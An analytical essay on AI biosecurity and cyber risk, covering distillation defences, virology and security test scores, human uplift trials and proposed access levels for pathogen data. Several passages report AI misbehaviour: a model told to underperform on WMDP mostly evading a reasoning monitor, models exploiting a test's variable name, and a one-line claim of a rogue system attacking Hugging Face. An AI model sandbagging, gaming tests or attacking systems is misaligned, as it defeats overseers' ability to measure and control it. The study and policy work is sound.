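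Earlier methods of altering traces often left visible damage, such as repeated words or sudden changes of topic. Hartman and colleagues point out that a distiller can recognise and discard such traces. Their method deletes a few influential sentences, mostly ones in which the model plans or checks its work, and leaves the final answer unchanged. Students trained on the shortened traces did consistently worse. Both teams worked with small students on mathematics and general reasoning, so it is uncertain whether either method would keep a large student from learning security skills.

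In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) also report that hiding traces gives incomplete protection, because some defences that look effective right after distillation fail once the student is trained further.

### What a 90 percent cut achieves

Anthropic estimated in October that its new defences had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent, which Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic calls this early evidence. The estimate can include only activity that the company recognises as distillation, so distillers who disguised their activity as ordinary use would make the defences seem more effective than they are.

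A student model's gain also doesn't shrink in proportion to its training data. In Lù and Reddy's web experiment, a student trained on about 31 percent of the examples kept 57 percent of the full gain, and one trained on about 12 percent kept less than a tenth. At that scale, a 90 percent cut in data would have removed nearly all the gain.

The laboratories work at a much larger scale. Even one percent of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would be 1.5 million, hundreds of times as many as the web student had. The comparison is loose, because many exchanges are useless for training and the web examples had passed a quality check. But a company that can choose the best few thousand from more than a million may not need the rest. The defences probably do more to hinder the copying of a broad range of skills than to prevent someone from copying a narrow one.

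Account bans have the same effect. 新智元 reports that OpenAI closes thousands of linked accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others, with the stated aim of making distillers get less data, more slowly and at a higher price.

None of these measures applies to open-weight teachers, because anyone who runs such a model can record its full reasoning. Both teachers that Zhuo and colleagues used to improve the Qwen models at security exercises were open-weight. Hiding traces can therefore protect only the skills that closed models have and open ones still lack. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, the protection for a particular skill lasts roughly that long.

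## Do higher test scores mean greater danger in practice?

Nearly all the evidence on fine-tuning, unlearning, filtering and distillation consists of test scores. For a model's correct answers about biology to cause harm, someone has to turn them into a workable plan, obtain materials and equipment, and carry out the laboratory work. That person also has to want to cause mass harm, which very few people do.

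As a rough model, we can multiply the chances of success at each stage for one person who is willing to try:

chance of success = correct answers × workable plan × materials × laboratory work

Suppose these chances are 80, 50, 50 and 5 percent, which gives an overall chance of 1 percent. A model with perfect answers would raise that only to 1.25 percent, whereas raising laboratory success from 5 to 20 percent would bring it to 4 percent. The numbers are invented, and the stages overlap, since a model that answers better may also help with planning and troubleshooting. Still, the stage where people usually fail has the most room for improvement, and in biology that may well be the laboratory work.

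Researchers have tested models' answers many times and people's plans several times, but have published only one large trial of laboratory work. Human studies mostly supply the materials or leave them out, though a few tests of models touch on obtaining them. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a version of the model without refusals usually got past one commercial program for screening DNA orders, but it used a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. No test of a model can measure how many people are willing to attempt an attack.

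### Virology scores, 2025 to 2026

In 2025, SecureBio compared models with virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own fields. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent on the whole test and outscored 94 percent of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Newer models have scored higher.

| Model | Tested by | Score (percent) |
|---|---|---|
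| o3, 2025 | SecureBio | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 52.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | SecureBio | about 54 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | 55.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 57.8 |
| Grok 4.6, 2026 | SpaceXAI | 67.4 |

SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each outscored every expert who had taken the test. The two scores for Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and differ partly because SecureBio leaves out questions that the model refuses. OpenAI's own figure rises to an upper limit of 63.1 percent if every refusal is counted as correct. The Grok score comes from SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. SpaceXAI ran that test itself, so Grok's lead over Astra may partly reflect a different set-up.

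Astra's other results in practical biology are mixed. OpenAI gave Astra the same two tests of troubleshooting faulty laboratory procedures that it had used for gpt-oss, and Astra beat the experts on only one. On the 108 questions about published procedures, Astra scored 41.4 percent, or 45.4 percent with refusals counted as correct, both below the experts' 54 percent. On the unpublished procedures, it scored 48.4 percent, compared with the experts' 36.4 percent.

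SpaceXAI reports 79.6 percent for Grok 4.6 on a test with the same name as the one where Astra scored 41.4. The two models' scores are much closer on most other tests, so the companies probably grade the answers differently.

### What a rising score can hide

Multiple-choice tests quickly become too easy for models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models were mostly below human experts on public biology tests in early 2023 and have since approached perfect scores on most of them, with the virology test an exception. Some of that progress is real knowledge, but a model can also score higher because it has seen the questions or has practised telling right answers from plausible wrong ones. Fine-tuning on specialist questions could raise a score either by adding knowledge or in these other ways, and the score alone would not show which.

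Grok's scores show how hard it is to tell whether a higher score means greater danger. Between versions 4.5 and 4.6, its score on a set of multiple-choice laboratory questions rose from 71.1 to 80.7 percent, while its score on open questions about procedures fell from 87.0 to 79.6 percent. Practice with the multiple-choice format would produce this pattern, but chance could too. Both open-question percentages fit a set of 108 questions, and in a set of that size the fall would be only eight questions.

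Tests can also contain clues that their designers overlooked. OpenAI retired a protein test after noticing that some versions of Astra had used the name of a variable in the test's software to work out how many of the five candidates were correct. It also retired a DNA-design test, partly because that test scored designs using another program's predictions, so a model could have scored well by learning to reproduce that program's mistakes.

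Test scores can also understate danger. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on WMDP, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors. Nobody has shown that Astra underperforms on such tests without being told to, but a low score is weaker evidence of safety if a model can deliberately underperform.

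### Novices answering questions with a model

A model's score is also a poor guide to what its users can do, so some researchers have tested people using models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several leading models of mid-2025 with novices who had only the internet. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program but were new to complex biological experiments, did longer computer-based tasks. Most of them did one task under one condition, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

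Accuracy rose from about 5 percent for novices without models to over 17 percent for novices with them, so those with models were right about three and a half times as often. They are usually said to have been 4.16 times as accurate, but that number is an odds ratio. The table shows some of the average scores, in percent.

| Task | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
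|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 |
| Questions on human pathogens | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 |
| One coding task | 16.7 | 77.8 | – |
| Long virology problem | 58.2 | 53.4 | – |

On the virology test, people with no background in biology who used a model did better than specialists without one. But participants can hand in the model's answers, so a model that knows more than its user will almost always raise the user's score on a question test, whether or not the user understands the answers.

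The participants often made the models' answers worse. On questions about molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2 percent by itself, while novices with models scored 25.3 percent and experts scored 32.5 percent. The novices had trouble telling good answers from bad ones. When participants said they were completely certain, they were right about 45 percent of the time with models and about 35 percent without them.

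The long virology problem was the only task set where models gave no benefit. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they had given every participant the scientific paper the problem came from, so participants only had to interpret it. If so, models help novices largely by finding the right source. This result is less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

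The written results also come from ten people, some of whom may have had experience in testing language models. Ordinary novices might get less help from the same models. Nearly 90 percent of the participants with models showed no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, so refusals probably didn't lower the scores much.

### Plans that nobody carries out

Planning is harder than answering questions because a person has to decide what to ask and fit the answers together. In the largest study of planning, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (July 2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues asked 527 non-experts to write plans for a fictional attacker in one of four fields: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. For most fields, the participants had some relevant education but no degree in the subject.

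One group worked with only the internet, and a second had an unreleased Amazon model from the start. A third wrote a plan with only the internet on the first day, then revised it with the model on the second. This let the researchers measure the model's help with writing a new plan separately from its help with revising an existing one. Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model, and each plan received four to six gradings.

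The researchers counted uplift as material only if the same measure improved for both new and revised plans. Each improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale. They also recorded two supplementary measures of the model's instructions.

| Field | Rated expert-level or better | Contained instruction, by keywords | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 97.8% | No |
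| Biological | 19% | 96.0% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 96.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 97.0% | No |

The chemical and radiological results show that similar instruction can produce different amounts of uplift. Experts rated about the same share of the work highly in both fields, but only the radiological plans improved enough to count as uplift. Gupta and colleagues report that Amazon then trained the model further and strengthened its filters, after which the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

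The keyword measure is much weaker evidence. A conversation counted as instruction if at least one reply contained both an instructional word, such as "procedure", and a technical one, such as "gram". A reply can pass with the wrong quantity, and a single wrong quantity can ruin an experiment. The measure also gave nearly the same figure in all four fields, so it could not have identified the one where the model made a material difference. Gupta and colleagues did not use it to decide whether there was material uplift.

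Their rule for material uplift was strict, so finding none in biology doesn't mean the model had no effect. A moderate improvement in new plans alone would not have met it. The result also fits an earlier RAND trial they cite, in which access to models from summer 2023 made no significant difference to the quality of biological attack plans.

Reflection AI used a different comparison before it released Beam. In a small trial, novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3 under a false name. Experts then checked the plans for 14 elements necessary for success in a laboratory. The comparison measures what Beam adds beyond a model that people can already download, but not how much either model adds to an internet search.

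All these planning studies rely on experts to predict the plans' chance of success, because nobody can ethically carry them out. These predictions are hard to check, though the one large laboratory trial roughly indicates how accurate such predictions are.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran that trial between June and August 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but their only instruction was safety training and a short course in using language models, and they had to work out themselves which materials they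 needed.

Their tasks were harmless versions of steps a researcher would use to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was the percentage of people who completed the three core tasks. The table compares this result with what the researchers had assumed when they planned the trial and with the forecasts of subject experts and experienced forecasters.

| | Internet only | With models |
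|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 18.8 | 40.4 |
| Outside forecast | 12.0 | 27.0 |
| Actual result | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Five of 76 people completed the core tasks with the internet alone, and four of 77 did so with models. The forecasters had expected about five times the actual success rate with models. The experts who graded Amazon's plans were judging something different, but the forecasters' error suggests that experts may overestimate how often novices can make a plan work.

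Too few people succeeded for the trial to show much about the size of the effect. The statistical range extends from a cut of about three-quarters in the success rate with models to a 2.6-fold increase. A trial like this would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36 percent of the time.

The models did help with smaller steps. On the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8 percent of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, a difference slightly too small to be statistically significant. Those who used models also succeeded about six days earlier on average. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked across four tasks. After the trial, they pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74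 to 2.62.

The result for the full workflow is consistent with the results for its steps. A person can get further through a procedure than before and still fail to complete it, and partial progress doesn't produce a pathogen. But if later models also help people with the last few steps, the success rate could rise quickly, because more people will already be getting that far.

### Why results on paper and at the bench differ

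O3 had outscored most virologists on the virology test, but novices who could use it were no more likely to finish the laboratory work. One reason is that a virologist who writes a test question has already noticed the relevant details, named them correctly and left out the rest. A novice looking at a dish of dying cells has to do all this before the model can help, and may not realise that anything is wrong. In the trial, 40 percent of the participants with models never uploaded an image.

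Models also made mistakes that novices could not catch. In the DNA assembly task, they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. People with models requested their first materials sooner than those without, but got the right ones about as often. An expert might have spotted the errors and asked again. A mistake that would lose one mark on a test can waste a week in the laboratory, and the participant may not know which of many steps caused the failure.

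Some skills are also hard to put into words. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because cell handling is easier to learn by watching someone do it. People who used the models more did no better on the cell task. Over the weeks, participants with models came to think the models were helping them less, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

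People with some training have fewer of these problems. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university-level biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask precise questions and judge the replies. SecureBio reached a similar view of GPT-5.5, which tended to discuss sensitive subjects in general terms and withhold practical detail. SecureBio judged that such general answers are probably of limited help to novices but could still help experienced people choose a direction and identify the difficulties.

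Some evidence suggests that models can improve real experiments when competent people do the laboratory work. In OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab*, GPT-5 worked with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio on a routine procedure. It proposed changes and analysed the results over several rounds, and found a new way to improve the procedure. The demonstration had no comparison group. No large laboratory trial seems to have measured how much models help trained biologists, who are fewer than novices but much closer to being able to do harm.

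The 2025 trial also used older models. Its participants received GPT-5 partway through, and the models of late 2026 are far stronger. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. OpenAI rates Astra High for biology as a precaution and notes that further laboratory trials could change that conclusion. Reflection AI is in the early stages of its own laboratory trials for more capable models.

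### Nobody has tested people with a fine-tuned model

These trials compared a model with the internet, or one model with another, and none measured the effect of fine-tuning. No published study appears to have compared what people can do with a model before and after it is fine-tuned in a hazardous field. The claim that such fine-tuning makes users more dangerous therefore rests on the models' own test scores and the assumption that people would benefit from the improvement.

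Such a trial would be large. With a success rate near 6 percent, as in Hong and colleagues' core tasks, researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling. Fine-tuning an already strong model would probably add less than that, and detecting a rise from 6 to 9 percent would take about 1,200 people in each group. Researchers could use fewer people if they chose a harmless task that about half the participants can complete, since detecting a rise from 50 to 65 percent would take about 170 in each group.

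The starting model would also need to have its refusals removed already, so that removing them didn't count as a gain, as it did in some of the gpt-oss scores.

Until someone runs a trial like this, a gain of a few points on a virology test is weak evidence of greater danger. Users in Zhang and colleagues' study failed to pass on much of what the models already knew, so they might pass on little of what fine-tuning added. But fine-tuning could help users a lot while barely changing a model's test score if it made the model better at asking them what they had seen or warning them about common mistakes.

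### Cybersecurity

The gap between a test and real use is narrower in cybersecurity than in biology, because a model can do the work itself. In biology, a person still has to do the physical work, even if the model's answer is perfect. In a security exercise, the model reads real code, runs real tools and gets feedback within seconds on whether an attempt has worked. It can then easily try again. It mostly needs computing power and a connection to the target.

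OpenAI's tests of Astra show how close test scores and practical danger can be. The company built an exercise from software flaws disclosed too recently for the model to have learned about them in training. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI is now reporting to the software's maintainers. During the test, Astra produced working attacks on real software, not just answers like those a model gives on a virology test.

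In a real case in 2026, a rogue OpenAI system targeted Hugging Face and needed no human to carry out the attack.

Security scores still need careful reading. Astra scored 100 percent on an older set of 41 flaws, but OpenAI thinks memorization may have inflated the result. On one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and used it.

According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. OpenAI nevertheless rated Astra Critical, a level defined partly by the ability to attack many hardened systems without human help. The two assessments may have used different targets or defined "hardened" differently.

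Finding a way in is only part of an attack, and models have not improved at the same rate on the other parts. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved all the individual exercises on network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94 and 85 percent respectively. On evading detection, Astra scored 52 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 percent. An attacker who needs to stay hidden for weeks could therefore gain much less from Astra than one who only needs to break in once.

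Biology also involves both digital and physical work. OpenAI reports that, in SecureBio's tests, a version of Astra without refusals rebuilt published biological AI tools to 83 percent of their original performance, compared with 69 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. For digital tasks like these, as in security, a higher score means that the model can do more of the actual work, but it is a much less reliable guide to what someone could achieve at a laboratory bench.

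## Who should have access to expert solutions and hazardous data?

Nobody has measured whether fine-tuning a model on expert solutions makes its users more dangerous, but people who hold such solutions already have to decide who gets them. Too much caution is easier to correct than too little, because a holder can release a withheld file later but can't recall one that strangers have copied.

### One record, several uses

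Suppose a virologist reads a model's advice about a failed experiment, marks a mistake and explains how to find the real cause. An evaluator can use this record to grade other models' answers. A company can use it to train a safety classifier, a program that screens requests and replies, to distinguish hazardous advice from harmless advice on similar subjects. A developer can also fine-tune a model on the explanation to improve the model's advice.

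All of them would use the same text, so the holder can't edit out the dangerous use. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, an article about the Virology Capabilities Test, describes expert-level troubleshooting as inherently dual-use, meaning it can aid beneficial research or serious harm.

The added risk from a leak depends on which parts of the record get out, who uses them, and what kind of model they train. A biological model trained on protein or DNA sequences can't process a written explanation, and a chatbot learns little from a table of measurements.

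| Material | What it could add to a language model | What it could add to a biological model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions alone | Familiarity with the field's problems, but no solutions | Almost nothing |
| Questions with short answers | Some facts, and a way to score the model's attempts | Almost nothing |
| Questions with full reasoning | The most per example, since every step is a possible correction | Almost nothing |
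| Raw scientific data, such as sequences and measurements | Little directly | The patterns behind its predictions |

Full reasoning traces need the most protection, as comparisons with bare answers in mathematics suggest. Short answers still carry some risk because they are enough to train a model with reinforcement learning.

Pathogen data and expert solutions need separate rules. Viral measurements can be used to retrain a protein model, and virologists' explanations can be used to fine-tune a chatbot on laboratory advice, so restricting access to one would not prevent misuse of the other.

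### Access levels for pathogen data

Bloomfield and colleagues make the most detailed proposal, which sorts raw data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by how much they expect each kind to help a model with dangerous tasks.

| Level | Kind of data | Main access control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority | None |
| 1 | The general make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
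| 2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect humans | Approved use |
| 4 | Variants more dangerous than known natural strains, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

The levels would apply only to newly created data, and governments would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues call the controlled data a narrow subset, but level 1 looks broad. It could include any new sequence from a virus that infects an animal or a plant, so many ordinary virologists would need managed access. The researchers call their examples preliminary and want experiments to test them.

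At the top two levels, scientists would use a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they run their own code and can take out only results that have been checked. Health researchers already study patient records this way, for example through OpenSAFELY in England. Training a model in such a system is harder to allow safely, because exporting its weights can also export much of what it learned. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore ban the export of weights trained on highly hazardous data. They acknowledge that existing trusted research environments aren't used for large-scale AI training, which would need special computing clusters.

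They also want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and committees would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. The deadline and the right to appeal are meant to avoid problems seen at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, where committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data and applicants have little or no chance to appeal. The rules would cover private laboratories as well as government grantees, and other countries would need similar ones, since data crosses borders easily.

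The case for controlling data is stronger for biological models than for chatbots. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* explains that these models can't recognize a user's intent or refuse a request, so preventing misuse depends mostly on outside controls. Jassi Pannu, who worked on the proposal, argues in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that legitimate researchers should have access to hazardous viral data, but that nobody should post it where "no one can track who downloads it".

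Axios also reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues write only that the researchers endorsed data controls at a conference, which doesn't mean they agreed to these five levels.

### How well the evidence fits the levels

The protein models rely on data from the viral family in question, which supports controls aimed at particular families. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some groups of viruses from a mid-sized model's pretraining data, its performance dropped mainly on those groups. Restricting data on one family might therefore do little harm to work on others.

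The same study supports the strict upper levels less well. Those levels cover laboratory measurements of what viruses do, whereas the pretraining filters removed sequences, which mostly belong in level 1. Training only on measurements of non-viral proteins, which Bloomfield and colleagues would leave open, closed 63 percent of the largest filtered model's original gap to the unfiltered one. A mixture that included viral proteins closed 82 percent.

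Wei and colleagues found that data on related viruses can partly replace the data a developer has removed, so very narrow controls could leave useful substitutes accessible.

### Too late, too broad or too slow

Much of the relevant data is already public, and the proposal would leave it that way. How much that weakens the controls depends partly on how fast new data accumulates. If the total doubles every d years and all the new data is restricted, then after t years:

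restricted share of all data = 1 − 2^(−t/d)

If the amount of data doubles every three years and only new data is restricted, half of all data would be restricted after three years and three-quarters after six. The restriction only helps if an attacker needs more data than was already public when it began, but public sequences were enough to retrain the protein models.

New rules would also burden academics more than companies. In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, Owens (2026) interviewed Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report on the subject, who pointed out that drug companies already restrict much of their data because they own it. Guerra was more concerned about open data and tools, including those from universities.

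The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) raises the more basic objection that nobody can reliably tell which features of the training data lead a neural network to a particular prediction. It is therefore not feasible to identify in advance a few data points whose removal would prevent dangerous predictions but preserve related useful ones. For example, a model that can predict whether a change makes a virus more harmful may also be able to confirm that a modified virus used to deliver a vaccine is harmless. The main option left is to exclude large amounts of data, which the National Academies expect would hinder research.

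The selective filtering in the protein study doesn't resolve this objection. It spared predictions about non-viral proteins, but both predictions in the vaccine example are about viruses, so a similar filter could damage both.

Tiered access avoids part of the problem, because an approved vaccine researcher can still train a model on restricted data. But the researcher may have to wait for permission and may not be allowed to take the model out of the system where it was trained. The National Academies describe two NIH systems for controlling access to human data. To use dbGaP, a genetic database, researchers must submit every request to a committee of federal employees. The All of Us programme mainly approves people rather than individual requests. Their institutions sign an agreement, and the researchers take training and pass an exam, then work inside a closed system. They can build a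 model there but can't take it out, so the National Academies doubt that All of Us is a suitable example for biological data used to train AI.

Approving people is quicker than reviewing each project, but a project review might reveal a suspicious one. Bloomfield and colleagues combine the two, checking identity at level 2 and intended use at level 3.

Delay would do the most harm during a new outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post otherwise sympathetic to the proposal, applies it to early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the virus on January 10, and Moderna and BioNTech were using early data to design vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the early research on how the virus enters cells and escapes antibodies might have fallen into level 3 or 4. An expert panel would have had to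 lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

Automatically exempting any virus newly found spreading among people would avoid the wait. But it would also release some of the most sensitive data without review, and a panel that later changed its mind couldn't get the data back. Waiting is also risky, because the experience of 2020 suggests that slow sharing could lead to many deaths.

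### Outsiders need data to check companies' claims

Secrecy also protects developers from scrutiny. In the European Union, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce biological risks. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that the companies' evaluations are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, and that outsiders can see little of how companies respond to worrying results. If only the companies hold good hazardous test questions, a regulator must largely trust the scores they report.

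Outsiders can't properly check Anthropic's finding about distilled models or Moonshot's measurement of its own filtering. Publishing everything or letting each company choose who may examine its data would fix this, but either option would have unacceptable drawbacks. METR's review of the gpt-oss study was useful, but it would be better if a neutral body selected the reviewers and let them publish their conclusions without the company's approval.

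### What data holders do now

Test developers already restrict access for two reasons. One is to keep answers out of training data. In *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026), a study of how well AI agents retrieve viral sequences, the researchers published their code but withheld the full test so that models couldn't memorise it, though other researchers can request access. The second reason is to avoid spreading dangerous skills, and it lasts longer. If a test leaks, its developer can write a new one to measure models, but that won't undo the spread of any dangerous skill the leaked material teaches. Developers should therefore not publish a hazardous test simply because they have stopped using it.

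SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists several tests that the organisation keeps private, including ones on molecular biology and human pathogens. SecureBio shares its virology test on request with organisations that have a record of work on biosecurity or AI safety. AI developers such as Reflection AI can qualify.

Sharing with vetted organisations works best when there are few of them. If each of n holders has a probability p of leaking the file in a given year, and the leaks are independent, then:

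chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each holder has an independent 0.5 percent chance of a leak in a year, which is an invented figure. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 10 percent with 20 holders and about 92 percent with 500. Better vetting lowers the risk per holder, but a test that becomes an industry standard has more holders. Evaluators can avoid adding holders by keeping the test themselves and running other people's models on it.

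Researchers also withhold the products of risky experiments. Maiwald and colleagues did not release their models' weights, the viral data they had removed or their fine-tuning code. They recognised that their main conclusion could be hazardous, but published it because it shows that filtering needs other safeguards. The paper still describes the methods in detail so that others can check them. Withholding the files therefore slows attempts to copy the experiment but does not prevent them.

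Publishing results without the test content is the easiest compromise. SecureBio runs a public dashboard with more than three years of scores for models from nine companies. Readers can follow the trend without seeing the private questions, but they can't judge whether those questions are good. AI companies make a similar compromise when they show customers summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full trace.

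Vetting individual users is less developed. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse the right biology questions, proposes three levels of access. Developers would remove the most hazardous information from pretraining data and have models refuse questions about it. Verified scientists with institutional oversight could access a second category, and everyone could access the rest. According to the paper, neighbouring fields have systems for verifying users through their institutions, but nobody has systematically deployed them for AI biosecurity. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) offers guidance on building such systems, including what makes a user legitimate and how to verify it.

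### Government rules adopted in 2026

Two new US policies cover related subjects but not this one. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on July 20, 2026, bans federal funding for experiments that make biological agents more dangerous in specified ways. It applies when researchers plan to create or modify an agent designed on a computer. Purely computational research, including work on models that design new agents, remains allowed unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern.

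The policy also places few requirements on publication. Research institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, but journals decide for themselves whether to give sensitive manuscripts extra review. A White House office will coordinate agencies' monitoring of developments that involve both AI and biology. Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue their own guidance, so the practical effect is still uncertain. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports experts' concern that limits on carefully regulated research could weaken preparation for outbreaks.

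On November 5, the White House adopted a policy on ordering synthetic DNA and similar material. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), everyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy this material from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence. The policy applies to suppliers and customers, but not necessarily to AI developers. It could stop someone from obtaining material that a model helped them design, but it doesn't affect who can train the model.

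Congress has considered bills that would make biological data easier to use. The *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act of 2026* (2026) would have the US standards agency define what makes biological data ready for AI, and its sponsors hope that combined datasets will help train advanced models. Better standards don't necessarily conflict with access controls, and Bloomfield and colleagues want both. But common formats would also save an attacker work, so it would be sensible to decide who can get the most sensitive data when the standards are set. The bill had not become law by mid-November.

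None of these measures, nor the EU's duties on model providers, sets up access levels for pathogen data or expert solutions.

### A public collection of expert feedback

If a government pays virologists, chemists and security researchers to correct models' answers and explain the corrections, taxpayers would normally expect to see the results. The National Academies describe how NIH has pushed grantees since 2003 to share more of their data, while making people apply for access to sensitive human genetic data.

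A similar exception makes sense for hazardous feedback. If good data is the main obstacle to retraining a filtered model, as O'Brien and colleagues suspect, a publicly funded, open archive of explained corrections could supply some of it. But keeping the whole collection secret would be wasteful, because universities and small companies would have to pay experts to repeat the work, while large companies could afford their own.

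The funder could divide the material by hazard before anyone starts writing, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose for pathogen data. Corrections about ordinary laboratory technique or defensive programming could be public. For the hazardous part, the funder could publish the scoring method, the experts' qualifications, how often they agreed and the models' results, but not the questions or explanations. Outside researchers could then judge much of the work's quality, and a few vetted researchers could inspect the withheld material in a secure system.

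Grading would be fairly easy to arrange. An evaluator can run an open-weight model inside the secure system and release only its scores. A closed model usually runs on its developer's servers, so the evaluator has to send the questions there. The developer should first agree not to keep the questions or train on them, and would not need to see the experts' explanations.

Companies that want to train safety classifiers would need to use more of the text. They could train them inside the secure system and take out the finished classifier once a check shows that it doesn't reveal the records it was trained on.

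Requests to train the skill itself are the hardest to judge because some applicants would have good reasons. For example, a model that troubleshoots experiments well could speed up vaccine research. The decision should depend mainly on what happens to the weights afterwards. A company that keeps them private and offers the model only to verified scientists can still withdraw access, but publishing them gives everyone the skill and makes vetting the company pointless. Someone other than the applicant or the funder should decide, with a deadline and a right of appeal.

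Britain may soon face a version of this problem. In October the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will work on detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines and treatments. According to the UK Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, largely as computing, credits and trusted access to models. When the lab's scientists correct these models' mistakes, they may produce this kind of expert feedback on the companies' systems. The announcement contains no terms on whether the companies may keep those corrections or train on them.
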